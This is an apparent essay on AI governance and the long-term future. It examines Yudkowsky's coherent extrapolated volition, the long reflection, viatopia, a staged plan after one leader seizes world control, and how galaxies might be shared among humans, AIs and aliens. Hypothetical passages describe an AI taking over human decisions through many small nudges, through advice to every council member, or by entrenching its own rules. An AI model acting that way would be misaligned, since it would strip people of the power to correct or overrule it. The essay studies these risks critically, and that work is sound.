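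We can't judge how much an AI has determined by the size of its interventions. It could determine the course of your life with a series of tiny nudges, each chosen because it knows exactly what you will do next. Yudkowsky accepts the awkward consequence that two AIs might do the same thing yet interfere with you to different degrees, because only one was aiming at a precise result. One commenter suggests looking instead at what the AI would have done if you had worked harder or less hard. This test is easier to apply because we don't have to know how the AI reached its decision.

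*Free to Optimize* proposes that the AI improve the background rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. People learn how gravity works and design aeroplanes that fly, rather than begging it to spare them. Yudkowsky wants the improved rules to be similarly stable and easy to understand, so that people can use them to improve their own futures. He compares this with courts that follow precedent, which lets people plan because they know how the law will treat them.

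The main objection in the comments is that the rules we would want may be too complicated. Suppose weapons stopped working whenever anyone pointed them at an innocent person. This rule would have prevented the massacre and takes one sentence to state. But something would have to decide who is innocent, and no simple law of physics could do that. People would then live under the judgement of an AI, even if they called it a law of nature. One reply points out that judges also reason in complicated ways, and we can often predict their decisions because we think in similar ways. That would help only if the AI's decisions were as easy for us to predict.

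An AI with very good predictions could also impose on the future by choosing rules to get particular results. It might pick an inheritance law because it foresaw which family would govern as a result in a hundred years. To leave the future open, it would have to choose rules for their general effects and keep them even when people used them in ways it didn't like.

Rules can also take away a great deal while leaving most details of people's lives alone. A law that bans one religion doesn't regulate its followers' jobs, houses or friendships, but it forbids what some of them care about most. So we need to look at whether people's own choices still decide the things that matter to them, and not just count the choices they have left.

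### Keeping the power to resist

An AI might explain itself well, make few permanent changes and promise to reverse anything people dislike. It would still dominate them in the republican sense if they couldn't make it keep that promise. So it matters whether people can refuse to cooperate, organise against the AI or overrule it.

Children who are brought up well become steadily more able to resist their parents. A constitution can protect people's ability to resist by providing for elections and independent courts. Anyone can end a conversation with an AI that is trying to persuade them, but it is hard to be on guard if you think you are talking to a person. Property rules in space would depend heavily on enforcement. If the AI controlled every ship and weapon, settlers who thought their share was unfair would have nobody else to turn to.

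We shouldn't want everyone to be able to resist everything, since the AI stops the massacre by making the soldiers unable to resist. People need the power to defend their own lives and their share in common decisions, which doesn't include the power to kill villagers. So we can't apply the criterion without some view about boundaries, and people disagree about those.

Another gap is that the dictator's loyal copies could have elections, courts and even weapons, yet would never use them against the regime. To leave later generations free, an AI would have to leave them able to change their minds as well as act.

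### Kind or degree?

Most of these differences are a matter of degree. A constitution that voters can amend by a simple majority is easier to change than one that requires two thirds, and one that requires 99% is permanent in practice. Shaping doesn't suddenly turn into imposing at any point on that scale. The same is true of how much an AI leaves open and how easily people can resist it.

Destroying people's ability to object to a change is different in kind from making a change they can still object to. If an AI bans paperclips, the people who make them can campaign against the ban. But if it rewires the makers' brains so that they no longer care about paperclips, none of them will want to campaign. So if an AI has made people unable to want a change undone, we should count them as unable to undo it.

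Even this kind of imposition isn't always wrong. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children. You have only a dart with a drug that would make him permanently kind and disloyal to Hitler, although he would never agree to it. Carlsmith thinks you may shoot him with the dart, but may not shoot a peaceful neighbour who collects paperclips.

So whether an AI imposes on people is a separate question from whether it is justified in doing so. The AI that disarms the soldiers imposes on them and is right to. An AI that entrenches its own property rules for every galaxy imposes on the people who will live there, and would need a much stronger justification than the rules being good.

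Small influences can also add up. Suppose an AI advises every member of a council of nine, and each member independently votes as it recommends 70% of the time. Any member can ignore the advice, but a majority will still follow it on about 90% of decisions. In a parliament of 101 members, the AI would get its way almost every time. It would control the parliament's decisions even though every member remained free to disagree with it. A limit on what the AI may do to each person wouldn't prevent this, so there would also have to be a limit on its total influence, and the criteria don't specify how high that limit should be.

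## Can the choice be handed to a fair process?

If an AI's operators shouldn't settle the future for everyone else, they could have the AI work out what everyone wants and act on that. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) suggested as the first goal to give a superintelligent AI.

### How it would work

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would obey him but not help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

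CEV would extend this to every living person and to much harder questions. The AI would model people's minds in enough detail to predict how their wishes would change in four ways:

1. If they knew more. This is the change that moves Fred to box B.
2. If they thought for longer and more clearly. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find an easier way after another week's thought.
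3. If they were closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people, but really he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count the murder as something Fred wants.
4. If they had grown up further together. People influence each other's values, so the AI would try to predict that as well.

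The AI then looks for agreement, and it gives a predicted wish less weight for three reasons. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred could turn out to want either of two things. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to Fred as he is today.

People's wishes will still conflict, and Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and clear they are as well as how many people share them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing about something specific. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might stop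 us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI leaves their options open. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it shuts down safely.

While he was still writing, Yudkowsky came to think that programmers shouldn't necessarily build in these rules about agreement at the start, and that people might choose them later. If a system requires compromise on everything, people also have to compromise on how to end that requirement, so a bad first version might be very hard to replace. CEV's main job would be to find out what humanity wants to replace it with, which could be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

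An AI running CEV would have global power but might not use much of it. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want it to provide "emergency first aid" and a small set of background rules, and otherwise leave them to run their own lives. If he was right, CEV would lead to something close to restraint. But if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on rebuilding every city, the AI would do so.

Yudkowsky himself thinks people shouldn't treat their friends this way. If Fred has heard our argument and still disagrees, we should accept his answer, and we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Our predictions are too unreliable, he says, and we are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good, though a well-designed AI might have neither fault.

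But even a perfect prediction isn't consent. CEV would treat the whole human species like the warehouse owners in our earlier example, who never got their hearing. Yudkowsky answers that the arrangement should be temporary. As people become wiser, their actual decisions will come closer to their volitions, until they can vote instead. He also says that CEV would have no moral authority, so nobody would have to change their opinions to match it, but that wouldn't exempt anyone from its effects.

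### Why the programmers get no extra votes

Writing down their own values would be simpler for the programmers, but Yudkowsky objects that people who propose "Four Great Moral Principles" for an AI never seem to ask what happens if they got the principles wrong. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, so a list of ten principles would leave out most of them. A powerful AI can do great damage by ignoring even one thing that matters.

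As Carlsmith points out, this objection only shows that the programmers should extrapolate their own values before using them. They need a different reason to include everyone else's values.

Yudkowsky's reason is fairness, and he argues for it with a thought experiment. Suppose al-Qaeda programmers are about to build a superintelligence. They are skilled enough to control it, but they fear making a mistake that would ruin the future of Islam. They would refuse if we told them to adopt our values, but we could suggest that they extrapolate what they would want if they knew more, and include everyone else in case their own errors run too deep. They might well give an American atheist the same advice. Both sides would accept the plan, because the programmers expect a wiser humanity to become Muslim and the atheist expects the opposite. Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow the advice he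 would give them.

This argument doesn't depend on anyone's values being correct, and it gives rival projects less to fight over. But it only persuades people who suspect they might be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. If each of us had to recommend a general policy without naming ourselves as the winner, none of us would recommend giving the world to Dennis. That gives the rest of us a good reason to ignore his claim, but it won't persuade Dennis if he owns the computers that run the AI.

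Yudkowsky wouldn't let the programmers steer the AI once it was running, but he would let them switch it off until they set it irrevocably in motion. Before then, they might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a no, they could try again with a slightly different design. He suggests a limit of about three tries, because each extra option gives the programmers more influence over the future. Choosing among *n* designs takes log₂ *n* bits, so three designs give them about 1.6 bits of influence, and sixteen would give them 4.

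The judge might also be the wrong person to ask. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. A judge with the same limitations could veto our moral progress. But without a judge, nobody would catch a process that had gone badly wrong.

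### Can a process be neutral?

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares applies similar reasoning to any group that finds itself in control. If a group has had to act to prevent a catastrophe, he wants it to leave the long-term future to a process that allows moral views to develop. He avoids describing CEV in detail because he finds that many people hear it as one more competing political faction.

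Soares is optimistic about this handover because people could take as long as they needed once the danger is over, and because human science has a good record of solving hard problems. He also thinks that a group competent enough to align an AI would probably be sane enough to notice the temptation to impose its own values on the future, and he reports that the serious alignment researchers he knows of are all trying to avoid doing so. The researchers' intentions are weak evidence about what would happen, because those who solve the technical problem may work for a company or a government whose leaders don't share their scruples.

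One commenter on the essay raises the more basic objection that no neutral procedure exists. The commenter borrows a comparison with train lines that share a track through a city and then separate. Different moral principles similarly agree about most ordinary cases but diverge beyond them. Each line continues the shared track, and nothing about the shared part makes one of them the neutral choice.

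This is a problem even for a single person. Suppose one version of CEV predicts what a devout woman would believe after a year alone in a library, and another predicts what she would believe after a year of arguing with people who disagree with her. She might keep her faith in one and lose it in the other. Both give her more knowledge and more time to think, and no further fact about her settles which one shows what she "really" wants. The commenter warns that some procedures would be plainly bad, such as an AI predicting how people would change after exposure to extreme stimuli and then reshaping human life to suit the result.

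The commenter thinks we can't find the right procedure by investigation, as we might look up a rule of chess, because morality doesn't work like that. If you aren't sure how much a fish's suffering matters, learning more about fish will help, but you could know every fact about them and still be unsure. Another commenter, more sympathetic to the idea that there are moral facts, replies that some philosophers think we can discover what is good by broadly scientific methods. If they are right, one procedure could be more accurate than another, not just more to our taste. But the operators would still have to choose a procedure before they knew which one was accurate.

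A defender of the essay says Soares meant that the operators' present values shouldn't count for more than other people's, or for more than the values people would reach with better understanding. On this reading, the future would still have a basis in human values. The defender accepts that no procedure is free of values, but thinks we don't yet know how many arbitrary choices CEV would involve, and guesses that there would be few or none on the most important moral questions.

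The defender also thinks Catholicism is false, and so predicts that Catholics would give it up if they reflected properly. A Catholic who heard this might suspect that someone had rigged the process, just as the defender might if it converted everyone to Catholicism. Like Yudkowsky's atheist and his al-Qaeda programmers, both might agree to the process only because each expects to win. The losing side would then have a reason to say the other had built it badly.

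I think Soares's main conclusion still holds. Operators don't need a neutral procedure to decline extra votes for themselves, just as a judge can treat two parties equally while applying a law that contains moral commitments. But they can't use the procedure they choose to avoid responsibility for its results. Yudkowsky admitted this when he wrote that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." If operators choose the version with the library, and it leads to a different world from the version with the arguments, they are responsible for that difference.

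Operators could reduce the effect of their choice by running several reasonable procedures and having the AI act only where the answers agree. The AI would then do less, because it would hold back wherever the procedures disagreed.

Soares guesses that extrapolating his own values would lead to much the same result as extrapolating everyone's, perhaps because his wiser self would hand the decision to humanity anyway. If he is right, he loses almost nothing by including everyone from the start. If he is wrong, leaving others out would impose his values on billions of people. So he should include everyone, unless their considered values are much worse than his.

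### Who counts?

Yudkowsky would include every human alive when the process starts. He would add others, such as chimpanzees, only if those humans' extrapolated wishes favoured it, because he doesn't want programmers to fix the membership forever. He doesn't assume that animals are unimportant, and suggests that our descendants may regard keeping chimpanzees in cages as a crime.

But the choice of starting members affects who gets protected. The AI will protect chickens if people would come to care about them after reflection, but otherwise no one in the process will represent them. We saw earlier that a procedure can be unfair if it shuts out those it harms. A parliament of slaveholders might free its slaves after enough reflection, but we wouldn't call it fair to make the slaves' freedom depend on that.

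Including animals directly is difficult, because it isn't clear what a hen would want if she knew more and thought faster. A hen changed enough to have an opinion about the future would no longer be much like a hen. Yudkowsky raises the same problem about babies. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult, so extrapolating only the baby's own wishes might produce a very intelligent infant. Children grow up as they do partly because their parents want them to. We could give the hen's welfare some weight without extrapolating her wishes, but then someone would have to decide how much it counts against what people want.

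Carlsmith argues that a fair process should probably include some AIs too. If we already share the world with AIs that are as intelligent as we are and matter morally, he doesn't see why a process based on fairness should stop at our species. If we excluded AIs because their values differ from ours and would make the future worse by our standards, we would have to exclude many humans for the same reason, and in the end might exclude everyone but the programmers.

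This is a strong reply to anyone who excludes AIs just for wanting different things. But unlike people, AIs can be copied. A company that ran ten billion copies of one AI could outvote all eight billion or so humans. The company would probably also have trained the AI's values, so its programmers would regain the extra votes that Yudkowsky denied them. We could give all the copies one vote between them, but that seems unfair if they have lived separately for years and now disagree.

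Carlsmith accepts that the details get difficult very quickly. He agrees with Yudkowsky's main advice, which was not to create such AIs until we are much readier, but he doubts that people will follow it. He also doesn't think that every mind should have whatever it wants. He distinguishes peaceful AIs that make paperclips in their own backyards from sadists who want to use theirs as torture chambers.

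### What if some people want to hurt others?

A process that includes everyone includes many cruel people. Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation will remove much of this cruelty. In his example, Fred wants to kill Steve but also wishes he were less hateful, and he stops wanting to kill Steve once the AI takes that wish into account. Hatred also tends to cancel out when people hate each other, because Indians who hate Pakistan and Pakistanis who hate India want opposite things. People who love everyone, as Gandhi and Martin Luther King did, want compatible things.

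However, hatred doesn't cancel out if most people share the same target. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 still want to punish 10 heretics, even after extrapolation. Each of the 90 wants this with a strength of 2, and each heretic objects with a strength of 10.

| How the process counts | For punishment | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 90 | 10 | Punish |
| Votes weighted by strength | 180 | 100 | Punish |
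| Weighted, with objections counted double | 180 | 200 | Leave them alone |
| The same, but the 90 care with a strength of 3 | 270 | 200 | Punish |

Giving extra weight to objections, as Yudkowsky suggested, saves the heretics in the third row. But it can't guarantee their safety, because a large enough group of people who are strongly enough opposed to them will outweigh their objections, whatever fixed multiplier is used.

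We could give everyone a veto instead. The heretics would be safe from a vote to punish them, but any one of the 90 could block a cure for cancer until the heretics agreed to some punishment. The threat would work best for people who cared more about punishing heretics than about curing cancer, so the process would reward that preference.

Yudkowsky considers a case where the victims have no vote. Suppose only 20% of people are nice, and someone proposes that anyone who owns a computer may do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The other 80% lose nothing, so the proposal passes. They could also vote to rewrite the process so that it includes only themselves. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that most people are like this, but he calls his own reasons for thinking so worthless and considers the outcome a real possibility.

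He still refuses to build in a list of rights. If he wrote down ten, he says, he would get at least three wrong, and predetermining the outcome would amount to taking over the world. He would rely on the Last Judge to switch the AI off if the result was horrifying. He guesses that humanity would adopt its own bill of rights soon after the process started.

He is correct that a badly chosen right can be dangerous. Someone who cared about privacy might have included a right to do as you please with your own computer, which would let people torture beings they create on it. But a narrow prohibition on creating beings in order to torture them is much less likely to be a mistake than the rest of CEV. And if every procedure reflects its designers' values, it seems odd to accept all their choices about how to extrapolate people's wishes but reject this one for not being neutral.

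A short list would probably grow, though. The pro-life operators we considered earlier would want to add a ban on abortion, and campaigners against factory farming would want one on eating meat. Operators could limit the list to protections that nearly everyone already accepts in principle, but it might then leave out victims whom most people still ignore.

Another way to protect minorities is to have the AI follow each person's volition separately instead of a collective decision. Yudkowsky thinks this could be a good final arrangement but would be a bad starting point, because the programmers would have to decide permanently who counts as an individual and how far one person may affect another. A collective process could later give way to one that leaves individuals alone, but he thinks an individual process could not rewrite itself. He also thinks a programmer who builds in libertarianism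 imposes it on humankind.

That reply is too hasty, because the heretics may lose their freedom if the majority decides, whereas the majority loses only its power over the heretics if each person decides separately. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger when it's unclear who counts as a separate person, as with the baby. A purely individual process would ignore parents who wanted their child to grow up, unless the baby wanted that too.

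### Putting off the decision

CEV replaces most of humanity's moral thinking with a prediction of how that thinking would go. Other proposals have people do the thinking themselves while somebody keeps the world safe.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats this as one version of viatopia, his name for a stage from which society can find its own way to a near-best future. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares a society looking for such a stage to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can see that a good education will keep options open.

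MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it. He thinks their record is terrible, since later generations have found most of their ideals repellent. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time without any larger plan. He thinks this won't be enough when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once, because people will have to decide which come first. For example, they may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down so that people can become wiser and better at cooperating.

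His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. These are useful whatever people decide to do later. He also wants a wide range of futures to remain possible, better arguments to win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

The last few items are harder to combine than the first few. To keep every future possible, a society would have to allow its members to abolish viatopia, but the stability requirement is meant to prevent that. Anyone who designs public debate so that the better arguments win needs some idea of which arguments are better. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that AI systems can persuade people through the amount of information they produce. A society that reflected for a century with the help of such systems might drift towards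 whatever the systems argued for.

*So you've taken over the world* gives a more detailed timetable for a less attractive situation. The leader of an AI project has sabotaged rival projects to avoid what a strategic AI estimated was a 25% chance of everyone dying, and now has enough robots to control the world. The essay describes this as a sign that something has gone horribly wrong, and then recommends steps for the first year:

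- On the first day, the leader picks a council of admired people and gives them a short constitution. They take charge within a month unless the leader changes the plan.
- In the first week, the leader intervenes as little as possible to reduce violent conflict, perhaps by hacking weapons or using drones if this won't cause escalation, and speeds up medical research.
- In the first month, the leader guarantees important rights to people and organisations, explains honestly to the world what has happened, and sets up an interim government.
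- In the first year, the leader gives everyone access to superhuman AI advice, and starts serious research into how to develop AI further without danger.

The interim government should then gradually become one that nearly every sensible person is happy with. Any long-term commitment made during this transition should have a "release valve", so that people can reverse it if a large majority comes to see it as a mistake.

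The proposals differ most in who would be in charge before the final decision:

| | Who finally decides | Who holds power until then | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CEV** | Everyone alive, as the AI predicts their wishes | The programmers, then the AI | The AI predicts badly, or people's wishes are cruel |
| **Long reflection** | Humanity, after debating | Whoever keeps the world safe | The guardians stay, or steer the debate |
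| **Viatopia** | A wiser society | Left open | The safeguards harden into permanent values |
| **Staged plan** | A mature government | One leader, then a council, then an interim government | The leader changes the plan, or the council resembles the leader |

Someone has to rule during a long reflection, because keeping humanity safe from catastrophe for centuries means stopping people from building dangerous weapons or grabbing territory in space. Whoever does this would have great power and could always claim that humanity hadn't finished thinking.

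If there were a 1% chance each year that the guardians would decide to keep power for good, the chance that they would do so within a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With an annual chance of 0.1%, it would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Bostrom's estimates suggest that a thousand years of delay would waste almost none of the universe's resources, but the guardians may cause a much greater loss than the delay.

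So a shorter reflection is safer if it is good enough. Soares agrees that delay has no value in itself, and suggests the process might be quick if aligned AIs, or people running as software on fast computers, did much of the thinking. But fewer people could follow a debate at that speed, and the rest would have to trust a summary of how it ended.

The staged plan deals with this danger by quickly moving power away from the leader. But as the essay admits, a leader who gives up power hastily may make mistakes that everyone regrets, while every extra day in charge adds to the harm of having seized power. The first council also consists of people the leader admires, so it will probably share many of the leader's blind spots. Other countries and organisations could choose members of their own, and the leader could give them real power to dismiss the council, but would have to do so while still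 strong enough to take that power back.

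## How could the rest of the universe be shared?

People may not need to agree on one future. The reachable universe is so large that they could divide it, with each group following its own ideals in its own part. To judge whether a division is fair, we first need to know who has a claim to places that nobody has reached.

### Who owns a distant galaxy?

A liberal had no complaint against the paperclip lovers while they kept their boxes in their own garages. In the second half of the thought experiment, Carlsmith makes them cleverer, more productive and better organised than everyone else. All their deals are honest and voluntary, and other people become richer and healthier because of them. But within a few decades they will have more power than all other groups combined, and most of the universe's resources will go into paperclips. Carlsmith asks us to suppose that they still obey the law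 and hide no suffering or slavery in their paperclip piles.

He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race for empty land, not to being invaded. People who hope to settle space often call distant galaxies humanity's "cosmic endowment". He says these galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense, so the paperclip lovers wouldn't be robbing us by taking them.

This argument also limits what the paperclip lovers can claim. If distant galaxies don't belong to humanity, they don't belong to the richest humans either. People who earn money honestly are entitled to buy what others own and want to sell, but nobody owns a galaxy yet. Before anyone can buy galaxies with money earned on Earth, somebody has to make a rule that allows it, and the rest of us can oppose that rule without stealing anything.

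*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* opposes one such rule, from an AI Futures Project scenario in which people receive claims on space that they can sell. The rich buy up other people's galaxies, so the distribution of wealth just before advanced AI arrives becomes permanent. Even the poor in this scenario are rich by today's standards. The essay replies that a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and that energy limits how long a mind can keep running. The owner of a single galaxy might therefore die about a thousand times sooner. People who expect such a future also have a reason to grab whatever they can now, and to fight safety measures that might delay their gains.

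The essay suggests two alternatives:

- **Shares that nobody can sell.** Russians received shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell, and most sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled the companies. A ban on selling, mortgaging or leasing shares of space would prevent this.
- **Allocation in stages.** People could allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell for a later decision. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the first stage would cover only a thousandth of the space within 10,000 light years.

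One commenter objects that people could cheat in the later rounds by copying themselves. The author suggests counting all the copies as one person, the same awkward answer we considered for copied AIs. Someone who never wants to leave Earth might gladly swap a galaxy for a better life at home, but the ban on sales would stop them. A compromise might let people make agreements about how they will use their shares, but not give the shares away.

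All of this assumes that property rights will still matter. *On owning galaxies* dismisses the idea of trading AI company shares for galaxies as a failure of imagination. A commenter on the essay agrees that property rights might not survive, but thinks they could. An AI that aimed at the moral good might redistribute everything, while one that followed its company's specification might leave existing owners in place.

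### What if somebody else is out there?

Some galaxies might be inhabited. In 2021 Hanson and three co-authors published a model of "loud" aliens, who expand, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model offers an explanation for why we appeared so early. If life must pass through several very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, most civilisations should appear long after ours, around stars that last much longer than the Sun. But if loud aliens will soon fill the universe, new civilisations can only arise before then, which makes our early appearance less surprising.

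Hanson and his co-authors estimated the model's three parameters from the number of unlikely steps in Earth's history, the date when we appeared and the absence of alien regions in our sky. If aliens expanded slowly, we would probably see some of those regions, so the model implies that they expand fast. On these estimates, loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

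Even 30 million galaxies would be only 0.15% of the 20 billion that Moorhouse and MacAskill think we could still affect. Galaxies we left alone wouldn't stay empty forever. If aliens would use a galaxy 80% as well as we would, leaving it to them would lose only a fifth of its value. But leaving it to aliens who enjoy cruelty could be much worse than leaving it empty.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that some civilisations expand. *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists reasons they might not. Coordinating across light years may be too difficult, or civilisations may hide because they fear attack. Others may stay dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient.

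In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asks how we should behave if we aren't alone. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences or agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be advanced civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because an infinite or extremely large universe would likely contain many advanced civilisations.

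Bostrom suggests that such beings may have norms, and that we may have reasons to respect them. One reason is prudence, because the host might be able to affect us. Another is ordinary consideration for others. If everyone else in your sleeping compartment on a train has asked to keep the window open, you may owe it to them to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to shut it. He adds that if morality is objective, beings who understand almost everything better than we do may also understand morality better.

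Bostrom concludes that we should build any superintelligence to be a good "cosmic citizen", which cooperates with others and doesn't push its own goals too hard. It might keep some resources for its makers' purposes, but its makers wouldn't decide how much. Votes might be allotted by civilisation, by population or by the energy each civilisation controls, and we shouldn't insist on the scheme we like best. He thinks even approaching the host with a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong.

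*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that this argument depends on a chain of assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a 17% chance that all five were true.

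I think the most serious objection concerns the host's authority. A norm depends on several parties expecting each other to comply. The essay counts a rule as domination if it holds only because one party can easily force it on everyone else. We might still obey such a rule out of fear, but power alone wouldn't make it morally binding, just as an aligned AI's power doesn't entitle it to rearrange our lives.

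Nobody knows what the host's norms would require, either. An AI that claimed to have worked them out could use them to justify almost anything, including overruling everyone on Earth. Bostrom's argument better supports leaving some resources uncommitted until we know more about who else might have a claim on them.

### Many communities

If people divide space among themselves, they need rules for living next to one another. Nozick described a set in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one kind of society would be best for everybody, and proposed a framework in which people could found whatever communities they liked and try to attract members, but could not force their own utopia on others.

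A community inside the framework could be much stricter than the framework itself. Its members might abolish private property or pray six times a day, as long as they had joined freely and could leave. A central authority would protect the right to leave and stop communities from attacking each other.

Space would give the communities plenty of room, but it would also make leaving harder. A woman who grows up around a distant star may have to travel for thousands of years to reach a different kind of society, and everyone she left behind will be dead when she arrives. A formal right to leave is of little use to her unless there are alternatives nearby. Children don't choose their community, and Nozick recognised that they were a difficult case for his framework.

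The framework suits people whose ideals are mainly about their own lives. It offers less to someone who wants the whole universe to contain as much happiness as possible, because she also cares about what happens in other communities' galaxies. To influence that, she has to offer their owners something in return.

### Dividing a hundred galaxies

Suppose two groups could fight over 100 galaxies, and each has a 50% chance of winning them all. The first group wants a good home, and *x* galaxies are worth ln(1 + *x*) to it, so each extra galaxy is worth less than the one before. The second group wants as much happiness as possible, so *x* galaxies are worth *x* to it. They consider a deal that gives 10 galaxies to the first group and 90 to the second.

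| | Value of the deal | Expected value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| **First group** | ln 11 ≈ 2.40 | ½ × ln 101 ≈ 2.31 |
| **Second group** | 90 | ½ × 100 = 50 |

Both groups prefer the deal. The first group would accept anything above √101 − 1 (about 9.05) galaxies, the number it values exactly as much as the fight. The second group needs more than 50. So any division that gives the first group between 9.05 and 50 galaxies makes both better off, though they still have to bargain over where in that range to settle.

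Bostrom thinks human values are more like the first group's. He says we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100, although the expected number of galaxies is the same. Most people's hopes for their own lives may fit this preference, but someone who values each extra happy galaxy as much as the last wouldn't share it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same idea on a larger scale. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants the greatest total happiness, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take every other reachable galaxy. Each side would get almost everything it wants, even if the minority were very small.

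Toby Ord uses "moral trade" to mean exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, both think the world has improved. In space, one group might want planets with a pleasant climate while another only wants energy, or one might want resources soon while another is happy to wait. Groups could also build a "hybrid" society, in which people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might share a galaxy whose inhabitants are both blissful and wise.

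The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI could make cooperation more attractive by greatly increasing what there is to share. He calls a future in which almost everyone gains a "Paretotopia". Suppose both groups have the first group's utility function. If they are fighting over 2 units, each would refuse a deal that offered it less than about 0.73 units, or 37% of the total. With 2,000 units, each would accept as little as about 44, or 2%. As the total grows, each side needs a smaller share to prefer a deal to a fight.

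### When trade fails

Now suppose both groups value every galaxy equally. Each expects 50 galaxies from the fight, so neither will accept fewer, and an even split gives them only certainty. But if fighting would ruin 10 galaxies, each side would expect only 45, and both would do better with any split that gave each more than 45. The total gain from sharing can't exceed what the war would destroy, unless they find a use of the galaxies that both value highly.

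Moorhouse and MacAskill think such hybrid uses are unlikely between two linear views, because each view probably implies a very specific best use of resources. Groups that seem similar may even have less to trade. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, neither will be satisfied with a temple to the other's god. Either of them could make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

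So the success of a linear view depends mainly on how much its supporters own before trading starts. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if 1 person in *N* is altruistic, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences. With one altruist per thousand people, altruists would be about 1% of that group. Other people might also develop linear preferences once they are rich, for example by wanting ever more copies of themselves.

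The timing of a bargain matters for the same reason. Today many people might give up distant galaxies for a comfortable life. Once everyone is comfortable, they will have to offer each other something else.

Threats can leave a group worse off than if it had never traded. Suppose our two groups have agreed on the 10–90 split, and the second group then threatens to fill some of its galaxies with suffering unless the first hands over 8 of its 10. If the suffering would lower the first group's utility from 2.40 to 0.40, it should give them up, because keeping 2 galaxies is worth about 1.10. But if it had fought at the start instead of trading, its expected utility would have been 2.31.

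Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value if bad things count for more than good ones. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. A law against threats might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would accept one or that it would last.

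### Goods that everyone values a little

As well as different ideals, people may share some goals that none of them cares about very much. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. If each person decides separately, they all simulate themselves. But if they all switch to the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of it, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

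A "moral public good" is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it themselves. Forethought also gives a more detailed model in which 10 billion people share $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what they spend on basic needs, *y* is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

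| | Basic needs | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One person owns everything** | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| **10 billion owners, no coordination** | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| **10 billion owners, coordinated** | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar that a person spends on simulations adds 0.025 to their utility, while a dollar they spend on the shared good adds almost nothing. But if everyone else matches that second dollar, the resulting $10 billion adds 0.05. Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to about 505.

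An aligned AI might serve an operator with the preferences in the top row. Such an operator would like the rest of the universe to flourish, but would spend almost all of it on copies of themselves.

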